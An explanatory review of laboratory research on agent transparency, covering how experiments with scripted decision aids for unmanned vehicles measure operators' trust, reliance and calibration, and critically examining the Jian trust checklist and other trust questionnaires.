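# Measuring trust, reliance and calibration in experiments on agent transparency

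## The standard experiment and its terms

Agent transparency experiments are laboratory studies of how people supervise machines that are right most of the time but not always. A participant acts as an operator working with an agent, a decision aid or autonomous system that recommends actions or carries them out. The experimenter varies the agent's transparency, which is how much the display shows the operator about the agent's aims, reasoning, expected outcomes and uncertainty. The experimenter then measures what the operator says about the agent (trust), what the operator does with its advice (reliance), and how well either one matches the agent's actual accuracy (calibration).

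Much of this work comes from defence research. Armed forces want one person to supervise several unmanned vehicles at once. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, points out that these operators carry a heavy workload and often have trouble understanding why an agent made a particular decision. One proposed remedy is to show the operator more of the agent's reasoning, and any test of it depends on how well the experimenter can measure trust and reliance.

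### One trial

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), an Australian experiment with 131 undergraduates, describes a trial in unusual detail. The operator sees a search area and two unmanned vehicles on a map, and has to send the vehicle that better suits the mission. Each vehicle has three numbers: the time it needs to reach the area, how easily a third party could discover it, and the fuel it will burn. Lower is better on all three. A separate window shows the weight of each number for that mission, for example 80, 10 and 10 per cent. Symbols on the map mark conditions such as rain, which change a vehicle's numbers only if they lie on its path.

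The agent in this experiment, the Recommender, does the same sum and puts forward one vehicle as Plan A and the other as Plan B. The operator has 25 seconds to accept Plan A or choose Plan B, and a missed deadline counts as a wrong answer. Feedback then shows whether the Recommender and the operator were each right. Each operator went through 200 missions, 100 with a low-transparency display and 100 with a high-transparency one.

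An example with invented figures illustrates the extra transparency. Time carries 80 per cent of the weight. Vehicle 1 needs 12 minutes and Vehicle 2 needs 15, but rain on Vehicle 1's path adds 5 minutes, so Vehicle 2 is the better choice. The agent overlooks the rain and recommends Vehicle 1. The low-transparency display shows the recommendation and a table with larger rows for the heavier weights, so the operator can catch the mistake only by redoing the calculation from the map. The high-transparency display adds bar graphs of the agent's own calculation. Vehicle 1's bar stands at 12 with no rain symbol above it, so an operator who compares the graph with the map can see that the agent overlooked the rain.

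Either display gives the operator enough information to find the right answer without the agent, which makes any single response harder to interpret. An operator who accepts Plan A may have followed the agent's recommendation without checking it, or may have done the calculation and reached the same answer.

### What the display shows

Many experimenters design their displays around the Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency model, which Chen, Procci and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (2014). Level 1 covers the agent's current state, goals, intentions and proposed actions. Level 2 adds its reasoning, including the constraints it considered. Level 3 adds projected outcomes, the likelihood of success or failure, and the uncertainty around those projections. Experiments usually make the levels cumulative, so a Level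 2 display includes everything from Level 1, but the model does not require this. Chen and colleagues suggest that an operator under time pressure may need only the proposed action and the projected outcome.

The labels "low" and "high" mean different things in different experiments. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, Mercado and colleagues (2016) used three displays. The lowest showed only the agent's plan, the next added its reasoning about factors such as speed and sensor coverage, and the highest added notes on uncertainty, such as how fog would affect speed. In the US Army's convoy experiments, described in *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (2017) by Wright, Chen and colleagues, the highest level added only when the agent had received its information. The 2024 Australian experiment had two displays, one roughly equal to Level 1 and the other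 to all three levels together, so researchers cannot tell which level produced a difference in results.

### Trust is an attitude, reliance is a behaviour

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Earlier writers had used the word to mean an expectation, a willingness to be vulnerable, or the act of depending on someone. To separate these meanings, Lee and See use a framework from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust is an attitude in this framework, and reliance is the observable behaviour that can follow from it, when the operator acts on the agent's advice or leaves a task to it.

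The separation matters because trust is only one influence on what an operator does. Lee and See also list workload, situation awareness and the operator's self-confidence. They mention operators who trust the automation and intend to use it but have no time to engage it, and cases where engaging it takes more effort than it saves. In the vehicle task, an operator who has little trust in the Recommender may still accept Plan A because the 25 seconds are nearly up. Another operator may trust it but choose Plan B because they are confident in a sum they got wrong. An experimenter who inferred trust from these choices would misjudge both operators.

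Experimenters therefore measure trust and reliance with different instruments. They usually measure trust by questionnaire, often with the 12-item Jian checklist, and reliance from the log of the operator's responses. In the 2024 experiment, the log held 200 decisions for each operator, while the operators answered the six-item trust questionnaire only twice, once after each block of 100 missions. Each trust score reflects experience over many missions, so researchers cannot match it to a particular decision.

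Laboratory participants also face rather little of the vulnerability in Lee and See's definition. The students in this experiment received course credit and could earn at most 30 Australian dollars for good performance. The trust they reported may be closer to an opinion of the Recommender's competence than to the attitude of someone who will be held responsible for a lost vehicle.

### Calibration and resolution

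An agent's actual reliability is the proportion of its recommendations that are correct. It was 75 per cent in the 2024 experiment. Perceived reliability is the operator's own estimate of that proportion. Trust calibration is how closely the operator's trust or perceived reliability matches the agent's actual reliability. Lee and See call it overtrust when trust exceeds what the automation can do, and distrust when trust falls short of it. Researchers have several formulas for scoring calibration.

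Calibration gives the experimenter a standard for judging a trust score. Chen and colleagues state that they do not expect trust to rise with transparency, because an operator should trust an agent less if the display reveals that it is unreliable. A higher trust rating under a more transparent display could therefore be an improvement or a mistake, depending on how good the agent is and how much the operator trusted it before.

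An operator can be well calibrated on average and still be unable to tell good advice from bad. Resolution is how much trust or perceived reliability rises and falls with real differences in the agent's reliability. In the 2024 experiment, about half of the operators saw a confidence label on each recommendation. Recommendations labelled "highly confident" were right 90 per cent of the time and those labelled "somewhat confident" 60 per cent. The two labels were equally common, so the agent was right 75 per cent of the time overall. An operator who put the agent's reliability at 75 per cent whatever the label would be exactly right on average but have no resolution. A second operator who estimated 85 per cent for "highly confident" and 55 per cent for "somewhat confident" would be five points too low on both but would capture the full difference between them. The second operator could better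 decide which recommendations to verify, that is, to check against other information before a decision.

### Four possible outcomes

Appropriate reliance means accepting the agent's advice when it is correct and rejecting it when it is wrong. With two kinds of advice and two responses, every completed trial falls into one of four cells.

| | Operator accepts | Operator rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is correct** | Correct acceptance | Incorrect rejection (disuse, under-reliance) |
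| **Advice is wrong** | Incorrect acceptance (misuse, over-reliance) | Correct rejection |

The terms misuse and disuse come from Parasuraman and Riley (1997), who used them more broadly than as labels for cells in a table. They defined misuse as over-reliance on automation, which can lead to failures of monitoring and biased decisions. They defined disuse as the neglect or underuse of automation, commonly caused by false alarms. Lee and See's example of misuse is the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Their example of disuse is some paper mills where operators rejected automated controllers and so gave up much of their potential benefit.

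Transparency experiments apply the terms "misuse" and "disuse" to single decisions, which makes cases easy to count but changes the terms' meaning somewhat. For example, an operator might check a wrong recommendation carefully, make an arithmetic error and accept the recommendation. The experiment would count this as misuse, although the operator did not over-rely on anything in Parasuraman and Riley's sense. Researchers need separate evidence to identify the habits behind these outcomes.

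Some papers label the same cells with terms from signal detection theory, which analyses how well people tell a signal from noise. Chen and colleagues call correct acceptance a hit, incorrect rejection a miss and incorrect acceptance a false alarm. The last term can be confusing because it refers to the operator's error of accepting bad advice, not to an actual alarm.

Their table also has a fifth row, for an operator who rightly overrides wrong advice but then makes a wrong adjustment. This cannot happen with only two plans, because rejecting a wrong Plan A leaves the operator with the right answer. It can happen when the task offers more than two options, as in an earlier route-planning study by Wright and colleagues, where participants chose among three routes.

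The agent's reliability also determines how many trials fall in each row. At 75 per cent reliability, 100 missions contain 75 correct recommendations and 25 wrong ones. An operator who accepts every recommendation without checking it gets 75 missions right, with a perfect rate of correct acceptance and no correct rejections. This operator's overall accuracy would look respectable, which is a good reason to report the two rows separately.

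### Compliance and reliance in research on alarms

Reliance has a narrower meaning in the study of alarms, which causes confusion because the two literatures often cite each other. In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, Meyer (2004) distinguished compliance, which is acting on an alarm when it sounds, from reliance, which is refraining from precautions while it is silent. A guard complies by investigating when the alarm rings and relies on it by skipping a patrol because it has not rung.

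False alarms should most directly reduce compliance, because they give people a reason to ignore the next alarm. Missed hazards give people a reason to keep checking even when the alarm is silent, so they should most directly reduce reliance. A single measure of "use of the alarm" would mix these two responses.

In the vehicle task the agent makes a recommendation on every mission, so the operator never relies on its silence. Accepting Plan A would be compliance in Meyer's terms, but most transparency researchers call it reliance. In a third usage, Chen and colleagues treat reliance as how many sources the operator consults and compliance as whether the operator follows the agent's suggestion. An operator who looks only at the agent's output and then declines to follow it has, on this usage, high reliance and low compliance. Anyone comparing reliance figures across papers has to check what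 the researchers counted.

### Who runs the experiments, and why the errors are scripted

The US Army Research Laboratory, working with the University of Central Florida, produced much of the early work, including the transparency model and the convoy studies. In Australia, the Defence Science and Technology Group reviewed that work in 2017, and researchers at the University of Western Australia have since run a series of experiments funded by the Australian Research Council. In one of these, *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), operators again agreed or disagreed with automated advice about unmanned vehicles. Another, *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (2025), tested whether the benefits of transparency depend on the display including a recommendation. Other groups have built their own tasks. Bobko, Hirshfield, Eloy and colleagues (2022), funded by the US Army Research Office,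 developed a configurable testbed for studying calibrated trust and used it to test hypotheses about an agent's transparency and reliability.

In some experiments in this literature, the operator never accepts or rejects anything. Bhaskara describes one in which participants watched a display about a robotic squad member, answered questions about its status and looked out for targets. Such a study can measure trust and situation awareness, but it provides no data for the four cells.

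Most of these experiments use a simulated agent whose mistakes are scripted. Calibration compares a participant's trust in the agent with the agent's actual reliability, so the experimenter must know that reliability to score it. With a real agent in a real environment, the right answer for a mission may be a matter of opinion, and the agent's reliability may change from week to week. With a script, the experimenter knows which vehicle is better on every mission and decides in advance which recommendations will be wrong.

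A script also provides enough errors to study. An agent that was right 99 per cent of the time would give each operator about one wrong recommendation per 100 missions, too few to estimate a rejection rate. The 2024 experimenters chose 75 per cent accuracy as a compromise. Earlier research suggests that people become more likely to rely on automation when its accuracy is above about 70 per cent, and 75 per cent still leaves 25 wrong recommendations in each block. The experimenters also balanced the types of error across the two blocks, so that neither display had an easier set of mistakes to catch.

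The experimenters did not tell operators the 75 per cent figure. The training described the Recommender as "only reasonably reliable", and operators had to judge its reliability more exactly from the feedback after each mission. In 10 per cent of the missions with correct advice, the script also included a slip by the Recommender that did not affect its choice of vehicle. Without these slips, an operator with the high-transparency display could have rejected Plan A at the first sign of any flaw and been right every time.

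Scripting makes the results harder to generalize, mainly those from the high-transparency condition. The bar graphs always show the calculation that produced the recommendation, so an attentive operator can find every consequential error. The experimenters built this property into the task, and an agent in the field may not have it.

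## The Jian trust checklist

Many transparency experiments measure trust with the Jian checklist, 12 statements that operators rate after a block of trials. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2025), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, call it by far the most frequently used trust questionnaire in research on people and AI. Its other names include the Trust in Automation Scale, the Trust between People and Automation scale and the Trust in Automated Systems Survey. Researchers also often change a word or two, such as replacing "the system" with "the AI", so the same checklist can look different from one paper to the next.

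### From words to statements

The checklist first appeared in a report for the US Air Force. In *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*, Jian, Bisantz and colleagues (1998) objected that earlier trust questionnaires rested on their designers' theories of trust. They wanted to start from how people use the words "trust" and "distrust", which they studied in three experiments where no participant operated a machine.

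The researchers began with 138 words from older questionnaires, dictionaries and thesauri. Seven graduate students in linguistics or English marked each word as positively related, negatively related or unrelated to trust. The students also described trust and distrust in their own words, which supplied 38 more candidates. The researchers then dropped words that most students thought irrelevant, and words whose relation to trust was not clearly positive or negative, such as "assertion".

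In the second experiment, 120 people from the university rated how closely each remaining word was related to trust or to distrust. Each person rated the words for only one of these concepts and in one context (automated systems, other people, or trust in general). Words with high trust ratings had low distrust ratings. For automated systems, the correlation between average trust and distrust ratings was −0.95, where −1 would mean perfect opposites. Jian and colleagues concluded that trust and distrust lie on a single dimension, so one scale could measure both.

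The third experiment used 30 words, half linked to trust and half to distrust. Thirty new participants rated the similarity of all 435 possible pairs on a scale from "totally different" to "almost the same". The researchers then ran a cluster analysis, which joins the most similar words first and keeps joining the nearest groups until all the words form one tree. Cutting the tree at a chosen height divides the words into separate groups. Jian and colleagues chose a height that gave about as many groups as an earlier analysis of the word ratings. This produced 12 groups, and they wrote one statement for each.

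Some of these statements stay close to the words they were based on. "Cruel" and "harm" became "The system's action will have a harmful or injurious outcome", and "beware" became "I am wary of the system". Others are less close, such as "The system is reliable", which represents a group of six words: "honesty", "promise", "reliability", "trustworthy", "friendship" and "love".

Expert reviewers at the HRI Scale Database, a George Mason University website about questionnaires for human–robot interaction, judged that the checklist's development met 46 per cent of the items on their list of good practice. One of their complaints concerns this last step. The participants judged words, whereas operators rate statements, and the reviewers could not tell from the 2000 article how the checklist's developers turned the words into statements or whether they ever tested the statements. The reviewers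 also noticed that the word groups behind the statements seem to match the tree for trust between people, when they should come from the tree for automated systems. The same mismatch appears in the 1998 report, and swapped captions may explain it. The report's text pairs "fidelity" with "loyalty" for automated systems and lists it alone for trust between people, but its diagrams show the two words side by side under the human–human label and apart under the human–machine one. The trees were similar, so the mix-up probably did little harm to the statements.

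Jian and colleagues called their own scale "proposed". They suggested validating it by making an automated system worse and checking that people both use the system less and give it lower ratings.

### Answers and scores

Operators rate each statement from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). The first five statements express distrust, beginning with "The system is deceptive". The other seven express trust, such as "I am confident in the system" and "The system is dependable". The last statement is "I am familiar with the system".

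To get a single trust score, the researcher reverses the five distrust answers by subtracting each from 8, so that a 2 becomes a 6, and then adds up or averages all 12. The 1998 report gives no scoring rule. Wright, Fiore and colleagues (2024), in *Re-examining the Trust in Autonomy (TIA) Scale as Trust and Distrust Factors*, attribute this one to the 2000 article. If T is an operator's average on the seven trust statements and D is the average on the five distrust statements before reversal, the combined average is:

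combined score = [7T + 5(8 − D)] / 12

Very different operators can get the same combined score. An operator who has just met the agent and has no particular complaint about it might have a T of about 3.6 and a D of 1, while another who is impressed by the agent but wary of it might have a T of 6 and a D of 4.4. Both have a combined score of 5. Such pairs should be rare if trust and distrust are opposites, in which case little is lost by using a single score. But if the two can vary separately, combining them obscures a difference that a display designer would want to know about.

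### One dimension or two

The correlation of −0.95 cannot settle this. It was calculated across words, using average ratings from different groups, so no participant rated both trust and distrust. It shows that words like "honesty" and "deception" have opposite meanings, but no participant rated a particular agent. An operator may well find an agent dependable on fuel estimates and still be wary of its choice of route.

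Researchers have since tested the question with factor analysis, which uses the correlations between people's answers to work out how many separate things a set of questions measures. If one attitude lies behind all 12 answers, a distrust statement should, after the reversal, correlate with a trust statement about as strongly as two statements of the same kind do. If there are two attitudes, answers within each group will correlate more strongly than answers from different groups. The analysis summarises these patterns as a small number of factors and gives each statement a loading on each factor, which measures how closely the statement follows that factor.

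Spain, Bustamante and Bliss ran the first such test in 2008. According to Wright and colleagues, 60 students did a monitoring task with an automated aid and filled in the checklist after each of three trials. Spain and colleagues used confirmatory factor analysis, in which the researcher specifies a structure in advance and checks how well the answers fit it. They compared models with a single factor, two unrelated factors and two factors that could correlate. The model with two correlated factors, one for trust and one for distrust, fitted best.

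Wright and colleagues pooled 503 questionnaires that 91 people had completed in six earlier US Army Research Laboratory studies. Participants supervised a vehicle driving through a simulated environment and worked with an agent to identify targets there. The researchers used exploratory factor analysis, which derives the number of factors from the correlations. Because some people had filled in the checklist many times, they repeated the analysis with only each person's first questionnaire.

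The two groups of statements are clear in the correlation table. With the distrust answers reversed, correlations range from 0.54 to 0.76 among the five distrust statements and from 0.57 to 0.90 among the seven trust statements, but only from 0.25 to 0.54 between a distrust statement and a trust statement. The analysis produced two factors with a correlation of 0.56 in the full data and 0.69 among the first questionnaires. The factors are therefore distinct, but people who score high on trust still tend to score low on distrust.

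The statement about familiarity fitted worst, which makes sense because operators become familiar with bad agents as well as good ones. When each operator works through several displays in turn, this answer may rise simply because time passes. A rise from 2 to 5 would add a quarter of a point to the combined score even if trust hadn't changed.

Wright and colleagues also claim that their two-factor model fits the data well, but the test they cite does not support this. The chi-square test of exact fit assumes that the model reproduces the true correlations perfectly, so a small p-value is evidence against the model. The p-value was below 0.001 for the full data and 0.010 for the 91 first questionnaires, so the test rejects exact fit both times. In large samples it often rejects useful models over trivial misfits, which might explain the first result, but 91 people is not a large sample. Wright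 and colleagues also do not report how badly a one-factor model would have done on the same test.

They discarded a questionnaire as contradictory if at least three of the first five answers were the same as at least four of the last seven. This rule removes people who tick the same number without reading. It also removes anyone who sincerely reports both high trust and high distrust, who would be the clearest evidence that trust and distrust are separate dimensions. Keeping either kind of respondent would have made the two groups of statements look less like opposites, so the two factors emerged despite the rule.

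Scharowski and colleagues ran the largest test and registered their hypotheses in advance. Their 1,485 American participants each watched two videos, one of an automated vehicle and one of a chatbot, with one AI behaving well and the other badly. The good vehicle drove safely through a city, and the bad one seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian at a crossing. The good chatbot answered simple questions correctly, and the bad one made errors such as saying that 50 is bigger than 5,000. Participants filled in the checklist after each video.

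Scharowski and colleagues compared a one-factor model with a two-factor model. The chi-square test rejected both. They also used three indices that measure the size of the misfit. Lower values are better for RMSEA and SRMR, and higher values are better for CFI.

| Index | One factor | Two factors | Standard for good fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMSEA | 0.157 | 0.103 | below 0.06 |
| SRMR | 0.085 | 0.051 | 0.08 or less |
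| CFI | 0.887 | 0.952 | 0.95 or more |

The one-factor model fails all three standards. The two-factor model fits clearly better but still misses the RMSEA standard by a wide margin. The chi-square figures in the Army report give an RMSEA of about 0.08, which also misses that standard. Neither study shows that two factors fully describe the answers.

The AI's behaviour, however, seems to affect trust and distrust as if they were opposite ends of one scale. Average trust was 2.57 points lower for the bad chatbot than for the good one, and average distrust was 2.50 points higher. For the vehicle, the differences were 2.04 and 2.05. An experimenter who only wanted to detect that one AI was worse than the other could have used a single score.

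Trust and distrust look more separate when the comparison is between people who watched the same video. Across all the questionnaires, the two scores correlated at −0.70, according to a table in the preprint by Scharowski and colleagues. Much of that comes from the contrast between good and bad AIs, which pushed the scores in opposite directions. The published means and standard deviations imply a correlation of only about −0.46 among people who watched the same video. Positive feelings during the video also correlated at 0.41 with trust but only −0.17 with distrust. If distrust were simply the opposite of trust, those two correlations would be equal in size. Scharowski and colleagues therefore advise researchers to average the trust and distrust statements separately and never to combine them.

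The two factors may reflect how the statements are worded rather than two separate attitudes. All the distrust statements are unfavourable to the system and all the trust statements are favourable. Some people tend to agree with whatever they read, and others misread negative statements. Either habit would make the favourable answers cluster together and the unfavourable ones cluster together, even if people had only one attitude. Scharowski and colleagues accept that this could account for their result, and note that it has distorted questionnaires on usability and website design. They reply that there are independent theoretical reasons to separate trust from distrust. Those reasons justify looking for two attitudes, but do not show that this questionnaire measures two. A better test would add statements that break the link between content and wording, such as "The system is unreliable",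 and check which group they fall into.

*Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025), a validation by researchers at Australia's national science agency and two universities, reaches a different recommendation from similar results. In each of its first two studies, 270 Americans read a short description of an AI application, such as a self-driving car or an assistant for choosing a phone plan. The researchers varied how well the application performed in the first study and how fairly it served the user in the second. The combined score was always at least one and a half standard deviations higher for the better version. Factor analysis again gave two factors, although "I am wary of the system" at first loaded on both. The researchers still kept the combined score because answers to different items were highly consistent. They also raised the wording problem and the possibility that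 both factors reflect a broader trust attitude.

Their argument from consistency is weak. They measure consistency with Cronbach's alpha, which rises with the average correlation between items and with the number of items. It was 0.94 in both studies. The correlations in the Army report fall into two obvious groups, yet they also imply an alpha of about 0.94 for all 12 statements. A high alpha is therefore what one would expect from two related attitudes, and it cannot show that there is only one.

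It is still an open question what the two factors mean, but transparency researchers do not need to resolve it if they report both averages. Readers can then calculate the combined score if they want to compare the result with older studies. If a paper reports only the combined score, readers cannot recover the two averages.

### One experiment scored both ways

Wright and colleagues used separate scores in a transparency experiment with 20 participants. An agent helped each participant classify people in a simulated environment as threats or non-threats, and learned from the participant's input. In the first condition, the display hid the agent's reasoning. In the second, it showed the reasoning behind each classification, but not how the agent used the participant's input. The explicit-learning condition also showed what the agent had inferred from that input. In the human-directed condition,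 participants had to fill in any missing reasoning before they classified the person. Everyone worked through one scenario of about 16 minutes in each condition and then completed the checklist.

The report gives the average trust and distrust scores. The combined scores in the last column follow from the formula above.

| Condition | Trust | Distrust | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning hidden | 4.67 | 2.42 | 5.05 |
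| Reasoning shown | 4.97 | 2.23 | 5.30 |
| Explicit learning | 5.16 | 2.14 | 5.45 |
| Human-directed learning | 4.50 | 2.55 | 4.90 |

For explicit learning, the combined score is (7 × 5.16 + 5 × (8 − 2.14)) / 12, or about 5.45. The same calculation gives about 4.90 for human-directed learning. A researcher with only the combined scores would report a drop of about 0.55 points.

Average trust fell by 0.66 points and average distrust rose by 0.41. Because there are more trust statements than distrust statements, the trust statements account for about 70 per cent of the change in the combined score. Distrust also stayed low, at 2.55 on a scale that starts at 1. Participants seem to have become less confident in the agent without coming to see it as deceptive or harmful. A designer might respond by making the agent more competent or by asking less of the operator, and would have less reason to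 worry about suspicion.

The statistical evidence for this reading is weak. The test for any overall effect of transparency on the combined score gave p = 0.051, which Wright and colleagues call significant although it is just above the usual 0.05 threshold. In pairwise comparisons, the combined score was significantly lower with human-directed learning than with explicit learning (p < 0.01). The evidence was weaker when trust and distrust were scored separately, because the combined score had added together small shifts in both. The fall in trust was only marginally significant (p < 0.06), and no change in distrust was significant. With 20 participants, the study could have missed a real change in distrust.

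Wright and colleagues also present a significant interaction between transparency condition and type of score as a benefit of the two-factor approach. The interaction means that trust and distrust scores changed differently across conditions. This would happen even if trust and distrust were perfect opposites, because one would fall whenever the other rose. The interaction therefore shows that the conditions affected the answers, but it doesn't help determine whether trust and distrust are separate.

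Their last piece of evidence comes from asking participants, several times during each scenario, how many errors the agent had made. Participants who perceived more errors gave lower trust scores in all four conditions. They also gave higher distrust scores, but this correlation was significant only when the reasoning was hidden. Wright and colleagues infer that the trust statements reflect perceived reliability and the distrust statements measure something else. They may be right, which would suggest using the trust average, rather than the distrust average, to compare with the agent's accuracy when measuring calibration. However, with 20 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.44 to be significant, and a significant correlation may be barely larger than a nonsignificant one.

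### Positive bias

The questionnaire may also push people's answers upwards, whatever they think of the agent. Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019) found in an experiment that the original version is skewed towards positive ratings (*Positive bias in the ‘Trust in Automated Systems Survey’?*). They also counted at least 100 reports that had used it unaltered, so the bias could affect a good part of the literature.

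Two features of the checklist could raise trust scores. First, the order is fixed, and five negative statements about the agent come before the first favourable one. An operator who has just denied that the agent is deceptive, underhanded and harmful may feel committed to a good opinion of it. Second, the negative statements are strongly worded. Few people would call a route planner underhanded even if its routes were poor, so they answer 1 or 2, which reverse scoring turns into 7 or 6. In the Army experiment with the reasoning hidden, the trust statements averaged 4.67, and the reversed distrust answers raised the combined score to 5.05.

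If the bias raises every rating by the same amount, it cancels out when a researcher compares two displays. But it matters when a researcher calls trust "high" because the average is above the midpoint of 4, or compares the score with the agent's actual reliability to judge whether operators trust the agent too much. Operators who already answer close to 7 also have little room to show that a better display has increased their trust.

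No one seems to have replied directly to the finding. Kohn et al. (2021), in a review of trust measurement, cite it when they warn that popular measures may be flawed. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* cites it as evidence that the checklist is widely used, and its four studies did not test for the bias.

### The three-item version

The twelve statements take long enough to answer that researchers usually give the checklist only at the end of a block, as the Australian vehicle experimenters did with their own six-item questionnaire. A researcher who wants to know how trust develops, or recovers after an error, needs more frequent ratings. Many have made up a single question instead, which nobody else has tested. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* therefore extracts a short form from the Jian checklist.

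They compared the 12 statements on four criteria, using the answers from their first two studies. Three criteria measured how well a statement agreed with the rest of the checklist, and the fourth was its correlation with people's stated intention to use the AI. The three statements that did best were that the person is confident in the system, that the system is reliable and that the person can trust it. Each is still rated from 1 to 7, and the trust score is the average of the three ratings.

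Two further studies, with 182 and 180 participants, tested the short form. Participants read a description of a better or worse AI assistant, then answered either the full checklist or the short form. On both versions, participants rated their trust in the better assistant significantly higher. This held whether the researchers varied the assistant's performance or its integrity, even though none of the short form's three statements mentions integrity.

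The researchers then checked how well trust scores predicted the intention to rely on the assistant, measured with statements such as "I would follow the system's recommendation". They controlled for age, gender, education, general tendency to trust people and machines, and which assistant the person had read about. In the performance study, an increase of one standard deviation in the short-form score was associated with an increase of 0.75 standard deviations in intention, compared with 0.83 for the full checklist. In the integrity study, the short form was the stronger predictor.

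These links are impressive for three questions, but the study's design made strong links more likely. The researchers chose the statements partly because they correlated with intention. Participants had only read about the assistant, and they rated trust and intention one after the other on similar seven-point scales. The researchers acknowledge that people do not always act on their intentions, and call for studies of actual behaviour. Each person answered the questionnaire only once, so its suitability for repeated use during a task is still an assumption.

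All three statements come from the trust side of the checklist, so the short form avoids having to combine trust with distrust, and probably avoids some of the rise in scores that the reversed answers cause. But it cannot measure distrust separately. If a transparent display exposed a flaw that made operators wary of an agent they still considered reliable, the short form could miss the change.

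## Other questionnaires, repeated ratings and physiological signals

The Jian checklist was developed from a study of trust-related words, while other trust questionnaires start from a theory of why people trust machines, often Lee and See's. Lee and See argue that an operator can base trust on an automated system's performance (what it does and how reliably), its process (how it works) or its purpose (why its designers built it). A display that reveals an agent's reasoning should most directly affect trust based on process, and a single trust score could hide that effect.

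### Questionnaires built from theory

Chancey and colleagues published a questionnaire with these three parts in 2017. They adapted it from an older one by Madsen and Gregor, which had 25 statements in five groups. Yamani, Long and colleagues explain in *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs* (2024) that "perceived reliability" became the performance part, "perceived understandability" became process and "faith" became purpose.

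Ratings of performance, process and purpose can change separately. In a flight-simulation experiment by Karpinsky and colleagues, participants did a tracking task with a joystick while an alarm system with 70 per cent reliability helped them watch the engine gauges. When the tracking became harder, participants rated the alarm lower on performance and process but not on purpose. The alarm had not got worse, so the lower ratings probably reflect the participants' workload.

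The process part measures how well the operator understands the automation, which is what designers of transparent displays want to improve. If only that score rises, the experimenter has learned that operators understood the explanations, but not much about whether they trust the agent more, so it makes sense to report the three parts separately.

Körber's questionnaire, published in 2019, covers more topics. The HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation (TiA)* entry lists 19 statements. Six are about the system's competence and reliability, and four are about how well the operator can understand and predict it. Two measure trust directly ("I trust the system" and "I can rely on the system"). The remaining seven are about the operator's experience with similar systems, the developers' good faith, and automation in general.

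A better display is unlikely to change participants' answers about how many similar systems they have used before. If transparency raised 12 of the answers by a full point and left the other seven unchanged, the average over all 19 would rise by only 0.63 points. The statements about developers are also awkward in a laboratory, because the experimenters developed the scripted agent and participants may not want to offend them.

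Körber's questionnaire has one advantage over the Jian checklist. It includes oppositely worded statements on the same subject, such as "The system works reliably" and "A system malfunction is likely", so a habit of agreeing with everything is less likely to make trust and distrust look separate. Reviewers at the HRI Scale Database rated the questionnaire's development at 62 per cent, compared with 46 per cent for the Jian checklist, but judged that its statements fail to capture trust as Körber defines it, which is a willingness to be vulnerable to the system's actions.

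Merritt's six-item scale is closer to asking people directly whether they trust the agent. Eloy, Doherty and colleagues (2022), in *Using fNIRS to Identify Transparency- and Reliability-Sensitive Markers of Trust*, used four of its items, including "I trust the AI agent on my team". Pairs of participants worked with a scripted agent to place crime-prevention resources on a map of Denver. The agent placed 12 pins in each six-minute round, and either person could move them. After each round, participants rated first the agent and then their human partner on the four items.

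Trust in the agent was 0.30 points lower when it gave no explanations and 0.31 points lower when it was less reliable. Without explanations, trust in the human partner also fell, by 0.13 points. Eloy and colleagues think the lack of explanations disrupted communication in the whole team. This fits the results better than the idea that a bad mood lowered trust in the partner, because participants also felt worse when the agent was less reliable, yet their trust in their partner barely changed.

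### When two scales disagree

Yamani and colleagues tested whether the Chancey and Jian questionnaires measure the same thing. They pooled the answers of 129 students from four experiments that used the same kind of alarm system. Because the students had answered more than once, they used a multilevel factor analysis, which separates differences between people from changes in one person's answers across trials. Without that separation, two questionnaires could seem to measure the same thing just because some people give high ratings to everything.

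The model had one overall factor for the three Chancey parts and another for Jian's trust and distrust statements. The correlation between the two factors was statistically significant but weak. Much of the mismatch came from the distrust statements, which predicted none of the Chancey parts, while the trust statements predicted all three with small to medium effects. An average of the trust statements alone should therefore be easier to compare with Chancey scores than the combined Jian score.

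Yamani and colleagues conclude that researchers who base their arguments on Lee and See's theory should not measure trust with the Jian checklist. Chancey co-wrote the paper, so the comparison is not entirely disinterested. The experiments also varied the operators' workload rather than the quality of the alarm. Scores on two scales could agree weakly when the alarm stays the same and still agree strongly in placing a bad agent below a good one.

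Even so, the four experiments show how much the choice of questionnaire can matter.

| What the experimenters varied | Chancey scale | Jian checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of the tracking task | Lower trust when tracking was harder | Lower trust when tracking was harder |
| Whether tracking had priority over other tasks | Priority removed the effect of workload on performance ratings | No such effect |
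| Two or three tasks at once | No clear difference | Higher trust with three tasks |
| Workload and frequency of interruptions | Workload affected trust, interruptions did not | Neither affected trust |

In three of the four studies, the researchers would have reached a different conclusion if they had used only one of the scales. The same could happen in transparency research. If one team finds that explanations raise trust on the Chancey scale and another finds no effect on the Jian checklist, the discrepancy may come from the displays or from the questionnaires. A reader can't tell which unless somebody uses both questionnaires in the same experiment.

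Researchers also need to know which scales detect changes in trust. *Sensitivity of Self-Report Measures of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2025) examines this question for teams of people and autonomous agents, on the grounds that surveys written for human teams or for automation may miss what is specific to mixed teams. The same proceedings carried a corrigendum, which is worth reading alongside the results.

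*Sensitivity of Trust Scales in the Face of Errors* compared two validated questionnaires with a single question in a COVID-19 triage scenario and found all three equally sensitive to changes in trust. If that holds elsewhere, one question may be enough to detect that trust has changed, although it won't show why. Scharowski and colleagues are more cautious, because results from home-made single questions are hard to compare across studies. A single question might also detect the effect of an obvious error by the agent but miss the probably smaller effect of a slightly better explanation.

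### What one rating at the end loses

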